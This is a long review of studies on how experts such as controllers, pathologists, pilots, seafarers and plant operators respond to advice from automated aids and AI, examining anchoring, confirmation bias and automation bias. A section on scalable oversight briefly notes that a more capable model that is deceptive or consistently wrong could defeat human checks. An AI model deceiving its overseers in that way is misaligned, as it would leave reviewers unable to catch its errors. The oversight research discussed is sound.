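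Controllers can also have good reasons for their preferred methods. Research that Westin reviews describes turning one aircraft behind another as a "set and forget" solution, because it takes one instruction and little monitoring. Turning it ahead of the other is riskier and harder to calculate. Controllers have to manage the traffic after accepting the advice, so it makes sense for them to prefer a method they can carry out reliably. In the four Shannon conflicts, some solutions were also better than others, for instance because they added less distance, so a controller who had found the shorter route was right to reject a longer one.

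The Shannon result is good evidence that people more readily accept advice that matches their own methods, but weak evidence of a bias. A better test would include some unsafe advice and record what controllers looked at before accepting it. If controllers missed more errors when the advice used their favourite method, despite having time to check, confirmation bias would be a much stronger explanation.

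### When an aid copies its user

Even if the controllers' preference is sensible, designing an aid around it could weaken oversight, because a controller and an aid can catch each other's mistakes only if their solutions sometimes differ.

Suppose a controller's preferred solution would be unsafe in 10 out of 1,000 conflicts. An independent aid that is right 99% of the time would propose something safe in nearly all of those ten, which would give the controller a reason to look again. An aid that has learned to copy the controller, and does so 90% of the time whether or not the solution is safe, would propose the same unsafe solution in about nine of the ten. The controller might feel more confident because the computer agreed, but its agreement would not be evidence that the solution was safe.

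The acceptance rate would also be high, so an organisation that judged the aid by that rate could easily mistake this false agreement for success. Westin warns that personalised systems can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform.

Some of this is avoidable. An aid could first rule out every unsafe solution and then use the controller's preferences to choose among the rest. Even an aid that only copied the controller's usual method might catch a one-off slip that departed from it, such as turning the wrong aircraft when tired, but it would not catch a bad habit.

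Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, a set of guidelines drawn from MAHALO. They say designers should not make imitating the user their main aim, and should test personalised aids against performance targets. An aid should look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where appropriate, and explain itself when it goes against them.

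Two of their other conclusions are harder to accept. They recommend giving advice before the operator has decided what to do. This may save time, but without the operator's independent first answer, no one can tell whether the operator agrees with the advice or defers to it. They also conclude that transparency is not required as long as the system is "doing the right thing". But in their scheme, an aid does "the right thing" when it matches the controller, and a matching solution can still be unsafe.

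Westin and colleagues acknowledge that an aid that matches its user will sometimes reproduce human errors. They suggest making the aid match controllers closely when it is new, then gradually reducing the match as trust grows, so that it can teach them better solutions. This might well get controllers to use the aid, but their trust would come from a period when it mostly repeated their own choices. That experience would give them little basis for deciding whether to follow the aid when it disagrees with them. To decide that, they would need to know how often it had been right in past disagreements.

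## Pathologists advised by an AI: confirmation bias and anchoring in one task

The air traffic controllers received only safe advice, so preferring a familiar solution did no harm. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) tested what experts do when the advice is sometimes wrong. Their participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other pathology worker. More than half had over 15 years of experience.

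The task was to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The percentage matters because genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates it, a laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

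Each participant made estimates for 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, for the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. Participants could also display coloured dots that marked which cells the AI had classified as tumour. The AI was a real image-recognition model, so its mistakes were realistic. It was trained on one collection of breast cancer images and was very accurate on about half of the test images, but made many errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The image blurred after three-quarters of the time, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

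The two-week gap makes the results harder to interpret. By then participants had probably forgotten their first estimates, so they were making new ones rather than revising old ones. Suppose a pathologist first says 50%, and two weeks later says 55% without looking at the AI's estimate of 60%. The pathologist would seem to have moved halfway to the AI's estimate, even though it had no influence. The experiment had no group that estimated twice without the AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

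### Do experts prefer advice that shares their mistake?

Rosbach and colleagues expected experts to accept wrong advice more readily when it erred in the same direction as their own first estimate. They first examined 216 cases in which the first, AI and final estimates were either all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. For each additional percentage point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's.

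Experts could have produced this result by giving the AI's figure the same weight every time, although the result seems to show that they followed the AI less when it disagreed with them more. Someone who always moves 39% of the way to the AI's figure leaves 61% of the gap, whether the gap is 10 points or 30. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they added a second test.

In the second test, experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of their own first estimate and 0.43 when it was further away. The researchers interpret this difference as confirmation bias.

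The difference is too uncertain to support that conclusion. The standard errors, which indicate how far off each figure might be by chance, are 0.17 and 0.06. Assuming the two figures are independent, the difference of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.18, so the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from −0.18 to 0.52. The close group also had only 78 cases, and it is hard to tell which of two numbers a final estimate followed when they are close together.

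How the researchers selected cases may also have created some of the difference. They kept only cases in which the final estimate was wrong. In the distant group the AI was sometimes right, and when an expert then adopted its estimate, the answer was correct and the researchers excluded the case. The distant group therefore lost some of the clearest examples of experts following the AI.

Even a real difference could be sensible. If an expert thinks 40%, an AI figure of 45% doesn't suggest that the AI has failed, but a figure of 90% may mean it has counted inflammatory cells as tumour cells. This AI was badly wrong on many of the images, so a large disagreement was a good reason to doubt it.

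The researchers also expected time pressure to strengthen the bias, but concluded that the pressure weakened it, because the 0.61 figure was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. However, that figure is only the share of the gap between the experts and the AI that remained. A simpler explanation is that experts moved about 35% of the way to the AI's answer without the countdown and 44% with it, regardless of whether the AI agreed with them.

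### Anchoring and automation bias in the same data

*Stuck on Suggestions* analyses the same experiment using all 560 estimates that experts made with the AI. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. A related measure of reliance also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

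The paper describes the 0.44 as a moderate anchoring effect, but a weight alone doesn't show a bias. The paper cites 0.5 as a generally rational weight for independent advice, and by that standard these experts moved slightly too little toward the advice. It also notes that people usually give advice a weight of about 0.3, but that doesn't make 0.3 the right weight. Some of the 0.44 may also come from experts taking a second look at the image, as in the example of the pathologist who ignored the AI.

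The AI's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37) when it was further away. Experts could apparently tell good advice from bad to some extent, although a second look would explain part of the difference, because a new estimate tends to improve on a poor first one. The 0.30 is the best evidence of anchoring here, since experts still moved towards advice worse than their own estimate. But they didn't know it was worse, and it is reasonable to give some weight to advice of uncertain quality.

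To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. They counted the cases in which an expert put a sample on the correct side of the threshold when working alone, but on the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. This happened in 38 of the 560 cases, or about 7%. The rate must be higher among cases where this mistake was possible, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

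Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 points without it, but with so few cases this difference could easily be chance.

With the AI's advice, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Practice may account for some of this improvement, because everyone worked alone first. The AI did not clearly help experts place samples on the correct side of the 25% threshold, which matters more to a patient than a small improvement in the average estimate. When experts followed its advice across the threshold, they corrected 29 errors and made 38 new ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

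### Three studies that asked for a judgment just before the advice

Three studies from 2026 avoid the two-week gap by showing people the advice straight after their first answer. They cover very different tasks, and none found strong evidence of confirmation bias.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces each. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) For each photograph, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then received an AI's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could change their answer.

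When participants were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, their belief changed by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. When the AI disagreed, their average belief fell from 97.6% to 77.6%. Participants who were almost sure that someone was under 21 raised their belief that the person was over 21 from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI disagreed. Those who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer changed their belief by about 8 points.

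This is close to the opposite of confirmation bias, which should make people resist contradiction and welcome support. Agreement had almost no effect even on people who were about 62% sure, who had more room to become surer than those already at 97%.

Half of the participants knew how often the AI was right for each age group, which makes it possible to apply Bayes' theorem. If the AI's judgment is independent of the participant's, an answer of "over 21" from the AI should raise a belief of 65% to about 84%, but a belief of 2.5% to only about 7%. So participants mostly ignored useful support and seem to have overreacted to contradiction. The overreaction may be less irrational than it looks, because participants were right only 62% of the time on their own, and anyone who suspected that their 2.5% was overconfident had reason to move further. Kovach and colleagues also found that the AI's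 advice raised accuracy only to 66%, although the AI was right 76% of the time.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, studied self-diagnosis with a voice assistant. For each of eight descriptions of symptoms, 81 participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The assistant then recommended a diagnosis, and they chose again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that half agreed with the participant's first choice. Participants heard both a humanlike and a machine-like voice, but the type of voice made no detectable difference.

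Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the assistant disagreed and in 1.2% when it agreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that automation bias alone could explain this. Their main evidence for confirmation bias is that confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement but fell by only 0.09 after disagreement. They argue that someone who treated both kinds of evidence equally would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gained after agreement.

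That argument doesn't work when people can change their answer. Suppose someone is 50% sure of diagnosis A and 25% sure of each of B and C. An assistant is right 80% of the time, and its errors are split evenly between the other two diagnoses. If it recommends A, the person's confidence in A should rise to 89%. If it recommends B, the person should switch to B and be 73% sure of it. An unbiased person would therefore report more confidence after either recommendation, and the increase would be larger when the assistant agreed with their first answer.

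Among participants who kept their diagnosis after the assistant disagreed, confidence fell by 0.36 points, still much less than it rose after agreement. But this group excludes the people the assistant persuaded most, because they had switched, and leaves those who found its advice least convincing. Confirmation bias may be involved, but this comparison can't establish it.

In the third study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

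On the easier images, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The totals behind these percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for other differences, the figures were 8.3% and 18.2%. Training may explain the gap, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets also scored higher in practice (77% compared with 52%), although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap.

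Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. They count advice as followed only if someone switched to it, and judging by the number of trials, they seem to have included every easy trial with AI advice. If so, many of the supposed rejections came from people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch.

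Participants had a guide that let them check the easier images themselves, so the low switching rates may not reflect confirmation bias. Someone who has correctly matched the wings and tail should keep their answer. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, so they were not simply ignoring advice they disagreed with. Participants in the self-diagnosis study, by contrast, had no medical training and no way to check, which may be why they switched so often.

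### Why two agreeing errors raise confidence

Rosbach and colleagues are most concerned about "false confirmation", in which a person and an AI make similar mistakes and the person becomes more confident. This can happen without any bias.

If a person is right on 62% of faces and an AI on 76%, as in the age study, and their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 faces both will be right on about 471 and both wrong on about 91. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time, so the person should become more confident. But the person can't tell which agreements are mistakes, so they become just as confident in those.

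Agreement is weaker evidence when both judgments are based on the same image, as with the radiologists' X-rays. People may not take this into account. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became more confident when opinions agreed, even if the opinions were redundant.

The pathologists rated their confidence at 3.87 out of 5 when they and the AI had made similar errors, and at 3.24 when the AI's estimate was far from their own. This fits false confirmation, but the two ratings come from different images, and the images on which the pathologist's and the AI's estimates were close may have looked easier. The self-diagnosis study gives better evidence because it measured confidence before and after each recommendation.

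Agreement also makes people less likely to recheck their answers. In the self-diagnosis study, participants took an average of 2.7 seconds to give their final answer after agreement and 6.0 seconds after disagreement. It is sensible to spend less time on an answer that is more likely to be right, but this also means people spend the least time checking mistakes they share with the system.

### Checking answers from an AI that knows more

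Shared mistakes are especially hard to catch when the person knows less than the AI. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to reliably check the work of more capable ones. In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods with participants who were told that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

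In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave an initial answer, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model had been asked the same questions directly beforehand and had answered three of each person's four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's original answer.

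Half of the participants first read arguments by the model for both possible answers, which was meant to reduce confirmation bias. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better than the other participants on questions the model had got wrong. That is encouraging, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Participants gave the right answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model itself gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from what the model told them, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a more capable model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models.

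The second study gave people more time and other sources to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer. The list did not help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

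After doing their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This is better evidence of confirmation bias than the pathologists' results, because good research should on average reduce confidence in a wrong answer. Participants may have looked for pages that supported the answer they had just read, or interpreted unclear pages in its favour. But GPT-4 may also have been wrong on questions where the available pages mislead non-experts, in which case even an impartial search could have made participants more confident.

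## Airline pilots and a computer's route: anchoring in flight planning

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared the routes 30 airline pilots chose with and without a computer's proposal, and recorded what the pilots looked at while deciding. Researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for routes, because a pilot can't fly halfway between a route east of a storm and one west of it. The program searched for the shortest route within set limits and did not learn from data, so the study is evidence about older automation.

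### Three versions of a planning tool

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. Each worked with a weather map on one monitor and the fuel, arrival time and turbulence for each route on another. The map could show the current weather or a one-hour forecast. Ten pilots used each version of the tool:

- With the sketch version, pilots drew routes by clicking on waypoints, and the computer worked out the fuel, times and best altitudes.
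- With the request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both functions, but the computer also proposed a route at the start, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation.

All 30 pilots replanned the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud as they worked.

On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet in Illinois, the computer's help was useful. Four of the ten pilots with the sketch version went south of a storm, where headwinds added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to the flight. Three pilots in that group never displayed the winds. Of the 20 pilots with the other two versions, 19 took the better route north of the storm.

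### The route between two thunderstorms

The third flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The pilots had to replan it two minutes after take-off, so they had flown almost none of the original route, unlike pilots who continue into bad weather late in a flight. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude.

The automatic version proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. The program treated the forecast as certain, and the gap was clear in the forecast. But summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. The route also passed very close to the forecast position of another intense storm.

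The strict limits made the proposal worse. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program proposed a western route, which Layton and colleagues consider more reasonable. If the pilot allowed neither, it proposed a route through the gap.

Four pilots with the automatic version and three with the request version chose the eastern route. One with the sketch version drew much the same route himself and chose it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That claim is too strong for a comparison of four pilots with one. If the version made no difference, five such choices would split at least this unevenly between two groups of ten about 30% of the time.

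### What the pilots examined

The think-aloud records are more informative than the final choices. All 30 pilots went north of a storm on the first flight, from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, but the records for that flight show most clearly how a proposal changed the planning.

Pilots with the sketch version had to build their route one leg at a time. At one waypoint they could turn towards Chicago or stay north for longer. To choose, they zoomed in on that part of the map and saw how close the shorter route came to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud whether the storm might move further north, and six of the ten took a more cautious route.

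Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 took the computer's shorter route. They mostly looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. None of the 20 worked out a southern alternative in detail, while four of the ten who sketched did. Only half of the pilots with the automatic version displayed the network of airways they could have used to build a different northern route, while nearly everyone in the other groups displayed it.

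The shorter route was acceptable on this flight, so the pilots who chose it made no mistake. Layton and colleagues had not expected the sketching pilots to be more cautious, and admit that they themselves had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could request a route. The automatic version therefore did not make pilots consider fewer alternatives. The groups also did not clearly differ in which weather displays they opened.

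The pilots differed in how thoroughly they tested each route. One pilot with the automatic version compared the proposed eastern route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, found moderate turbulence along its last third, rejected it and accepted the eastern route instead. A pilot with the request version found similar turbulence on his own western route, but raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it and chose that route.

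Like the first pilot, several pilots with the automatic version rejected the western route because of one flaw and went back to the computer's route without discussing what would happen if the storms beside it moved. They may have thought about this without saying so. But the first pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen, so he had probably not weighed the two properly at the time.

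### Anchoring, reduced search or reasonable trust?

Reduced search describes the Portland flight well, since pilots with a proposal worked out fewer alternatives. It doesn't explain the San Antonio flight, where pilots with the automatic version explored the most. Their problem was closer to uneven checking, which could also be confirmation bias if they were looking for reasons to keep the first route.

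The pilots might also have used a common shortcut, rejecting options because of a single flaw, which can lead to a bad plan even without advice. The pilot who drew the eastern route himself chose each waypoint by looking only at the next leg, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. With the automatic version, though, the computer determined which plan remained after pilots had rejected the others.

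Some trust in the computer was also reasonable. It had made good proposals for the first two flights, and it was better than the pilots at finding short routes. A pilot might have assumed that it had also allowed for forecast errors. Layton and colleagues object to "overreliance" as an explanation because these pilots did generate and evaluate alternatives. They are right that the label explains little, but trust could still have led the pilots to check the computer's route less strictly than their own.

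The experiment can't show anchoring, because the proposed route contained real information. It was the shortest route that avoided all the forecast turbulence and precipitation. The sketch and automatic versions also differed in two ways, since pilots with the automatic version saw a proposal and no longer had to draw a route leg by leg.

The request version is a better comparison for testing whether an early proposal is worse than one the pilot asks for. Four pilots chose the poor route when the computer proposed it immediately, and three chose it when they had to request a route. This difference is no evidence that the timing mattered, although some pilots with the request version asked for a route after only a brief look at the weather.

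To isolate anchoring, researchers could show pilots a route and then tell them that the computer had used an outdated forecast. If they still chose that route more often than pilots who had never seen it, trust in the computer would be a poor explanation. A helicopter experiment came fairly close to this design, because some of the suggestions given in it became visibly wrong.

### A suggested route that crosses bad weather

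Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, had eight pilots fly a simulated helicopter between target points while avoiding patches of bad weather. Each pilot used three displays:

- A plain map showed the targets and the weather.
- A route display added one suggested route, with no more than one turn between targets.
- A range display instead showed every safe place to make a single turn, with ellipses marking how much distance each would add.

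The researchers then created two situations that the aids could not handle. In one, the shortest route went through a gap between two weather patches but needed two turns, so the route display suggested going around both patches. All eight pilots found the gap with the plain map and seven did with the range display, but only two did with the route display. The difference between the displays was statistically significant. But following the suggestion was safe and saved planning effort while the pilot was flying by hand, so some pilots may have had good reasons to accept a longer route.

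In the other situation, a new weather patch appeared that the aid's calculations did not include. The display still showed the aid's suggested route, which now ran straight through bad weather. The new patch also made it shorter to go around the other side.

No pilot flew into the weather, but four of the eight stayed on the suggested side and added a detour. Two pilots took the longer side when using the plain map, and one did when using the range display. Friesen and colleagues suggest that the old route had "primed" the pilots to go that way.

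This is the best evidence of anchoring in these flight experiments, because pilots could see that the suggested route was no longer usable and half of them still kept its direction. But the route display led to only two more poor choices than the plain map, and the difference between displays was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Extending a line already on the screen is also easier than planning a new route, especially with both hands on the controls, so a pilot trying to save effort could make the same choice as one who was anchored.

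With the new weather patch, three of the seven pilots whose fuel predictions the researchers could use thought they had enough fuel for the leg when they didn't. All three had taken the longer detour while using the route display. Nobody made that mistake with the plain map.

Pilots nevertheless liked the route display best, even when its advice was wrong. Many did not realise they had chosen a worse route, so their approval is a poor guide to how well an aid works, as are the air traffic controllers' acceptance rates.

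The range display avoided most of the harm caused by the route display, but it did not improve pilots' choices over the plain map in these situations. Pilots made the best choice in 14 of 16 cases with either the range display or the plain map, compared with 6 of 16 with the route display. Several pilots found the range display hard to learn.

### Recommendations and hints during a diversion

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested another alternative to a single answer with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. The pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and had to choose another airport when they couldn't continue as planned. All had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information, and eight used only this table.

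Another eight pilots also got up to three recommended airports. A third group of eight got no recommendations, but the system marked possible problems in yellow or red, during normal flight and in an emergency. The last eight got these markings during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The researchers call the system AI, but it ranked airports with a scoring formula that they had tuned by hand.

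The most useful scenario for studying poor advice began with a power cut that closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which also has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other aircraft would be diverting there too, and Hanover was running out of space. The system did not take traffic into account, and Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

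| Version | Chose Hanover | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant. Trust in the system is a weak explanation for it, because the pilots knew that the system's ranking did not account for traffic. They may have stopped looking for other considerations once they had a plausible answer. In the group with recommendations alone, the two pilots who thought of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. That fits this explanation, although more careful pilots might also be more likely both to work out their own options and to think of traffic.

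The number who thought of traffic changed less, from five to two. Two of the pilots with only the table avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, so they made a good decision without noticing the main problem. Zhang and colleagues counted every choice of Hanover made without considering traffic as overreliance. This count can show whether the aid is associated with that mistake, but not whether pilots anchored on Hanover or stopped searching too early.

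Hints did not clearly solve the problem. Four pilots given only hints chose Hanover, and the small differences among the three groups given more than the table could be due to chance. The hints could also mislead pilots. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots given only the table either briefly dismissed the wet runway or did not mention it.

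In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack on a flight from Tenerife to Munich, and the system recommended Casablanca. Four pilots who had helped to plan the study had said they would prefer Faro or a return to Tenerife, but 31 of the 32 pilots in the experiment chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots who had only the table, without the system's advice, chose it too, mainly because it was about ten minutes closer. Without that group, the result could have looked like deference to the computer.

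Many pilots who received hints during normal flight had chosen Casablanca for an urgent landing before the emergency. Six of the eight who then received recommendations used them to confirm their own choice. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who received only recommendations, although the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.073). Pilots with only recommendations decided no faster than pilots with only hints, because they had to check the recommendations. If an aid must recommend something, it may be better to help pilots form a plan first. This worked less well in the Hamburg scenario, because pilots had prepared for an urgent landing but needed a convenient airport near their destination.

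### Route and manoeuvre advice on ships

None of three recent studies of advice to seafarers measured anchoring. They mainly measured what seafarers thought of the advice.

Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, put 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them students, in a ship's bridge simulator. In some runs, the navigators had a system that suggested changes of course or speed, on the assumption that other ships would hold their own course and speed. The researchers then interviewed the navigators in groups.

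The navigators liked suggestions that matched their own plans, much as the Shannon air traffic controllers had. One said it felt like having a co-pilot. They quickly dismissed the system if it disagreed with them early in a run, but seemed more tolerant of later disagreements if it had agreed with them early on. That could be an effect of first impressions, but it is also sensible to trust a system more after it has made suggestions you can recognise as good. The paper reports themes from the interviews, but not how often navigators followed a suggestion or how it changed their manoeuvres. The runs without the system could have provided a comparison.

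Route planning would be a good task for measuring anchoring, because researchers can compare the route a seafarer chooses with the one the computer suggested. In *Autonomy aweigh*, Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues (2025) asked 20 seafarers in a simulator and 48 online to plan routes that used as little fuel as possible. Each participant used an ordinary digital chart, an aid that suggested routes, and a version of the aid that let them edit its suggestions.

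Editing increased their trust in the aid, from 4.0 to 5.0 out of 7 in the simulator and from 4.1 to 4.4 online. They also felt more in control. But Zoubir and colleagues did not report how far people moved the suggested routes, or whether the edited routes were closer to the suggestions than routes drawn from scratch. Someone can feel in control while making small changes to a poor starting point. One suggested route through the Strait of Messina did not allow for the need to take a pilot on board, an omission that a beginner might miss even if an experienced seafarer might notice it.

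Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, collected 66 completed surveys from seafarers and nautical students. Participants looked at images of ships at risk of collision and described what they would do. They then saw the same situations with a simulated AI assistant's decision and a simple explanation. This order is right for measuring the influence of advice, but the researchers report no second decision to compare with the first. Participants instead rated their agreement with the statement that they had changed what they intended to do after seeing the assistant. The median answer was 2 out of 5, or mild disagreement.

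That answer doesn't show that seafarers resist anchoring. The assistant was always right and most participants' own decisions were already correct, so they had little reason to change them. For the same reason, the survey couldn't show whether seafarers would make commission errors like those studied in plant control rooms.

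## Fault diagnosis in plant control rooms: checking the evidence and still accepting a wrong answer

When something goes wrong in a power station or chemical plant, control room operators have to identify the fault from alarms and gauges. An aid that names the wrong fault can mislead them, but crews also settle on wrong diagnoses without any advice. Knowing how trained crews behave on their own helps us judge how much harm the aid does.

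### Nuclear crews without an aid

*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) analysed recordings of five crews of licensed nuclear operators, which other researchers had made in 2014 in a realistic simulator at Halden in Norway. In an emergency, nuclear operators follow written procedures for each symptom and don't have to know its cause. The researchers designed two emergencies in which following the procedures was not enough.

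In the first, a blast near the plant damaged two of its three steam generators, where hot water from the reactor boils clean water to make steam. A small leak began in generator 2 after 12 minutes. Another began in generator 3 after 20 minutes and became much larger. The crew had to isolate both generators to avoid releasing radioactive material into the air. But a large leak can raise the radiation readings of neighbouring generators, which operators call "shine", so the readings did not clearly show that generator 2 was leaking too.

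Andersen and colleagues counted two behaviours as confirmation bias: sticking to an early hypothesis, and looking only for signs that would appear if the hypothesis were true (confirmatory search). They don't give a total number of biased decisions, but they describe what each crew did. Four of the five crews decided that only one generator was damaged, and three of them never changed their minds. The fourth changed its mind only when a field operator (a worker out in the plant, played by the experimenters) called to report radiation in both generators.

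The remaining crew talked about the "ruptured steam generator or generators", asked about generator 2 and made sure it got an answer. An expert rated this crew 4.7 out of 5 and the others between 2.7 and 3.8.

In the second emergency, several leaks drained cooling water from the reactor. Most crews again kept their first hypothesis. The procedures did not require a search for the leaks, and three crews made little or no effort to find them. The two crews that searched hardest scored 4.0 and 2.5, so searching did not guarantee a good result.

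This is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it first seems. Shine is common, and the pressure in generator 2 was steady for long periods, so it was reasonable to suspect a single leak. Two of the three crews that missed the second leak sent a field operator to take samples that could have proved them wrong, but then did not ask for the results. That looks more like forgetting than searching for confirming evidence, especially since crews mostly dropped these efforts once they had started the emergency procedures. The third crew is a better example of the bias. Two of its members repeatedly suggested testing generator 2, but their supervisor believed otherwise and did not act on the suggestion.

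Andersen and colleagues call their study exploratory. One of them selected and categorised the events after reading a detailed account of how each crew had performed, partly to look for links to theory. The simulated plant differed from those the operators normally ran, and the researchers think some crews may have relied on habits that worked at their own plants. The study shows that licensed crews can miss a second fault without a computer misleading them, but three crews out of five is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

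### An aid that is right 18 times and then wrong

A series of experiments in Berlin compared engineering students who had a diagnostic aid with others who had none. The students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which resembles a small control room. When a fault, such as a blocked or leaking valve, set off an alarm, the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

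The aid named a fault each time the alarm went off. Students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each of these stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for only 10 seconds, so the computer could log everything they looked at. Because the researchers decided in advance when the aid would be wrong, these experiments are evidence about older automation, not AI.

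*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two of the experiments. In the first, 14 students worked without an aid and 42 worked with one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next. The researchers had warned students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

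Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without it misdiagnosed the same fault. The aid therefore caused most of these errors, something an accident investigation can't establish.

Even so, students with the aid made fewer mistakes overall. They got nearly all of the other 18 faults right, while students without it got about 9% of them wrong. That works out at roughly 0.4 wrong diagnoses per student with the aid and 1.7 without it. At these rates, the aid would reduce errors as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five, although people would probably check more carefully if it failed that often. In a real plant, one wrong diagnosis can be far more serious than another, so the severity of errors matters as well as their number. In the simulation, a student who ordered the wrong repair could try again.

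### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Failure to check does not explain most of the errors. According to the log, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. The other seven had skipped at least one.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who accepted it had kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they saw, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing".

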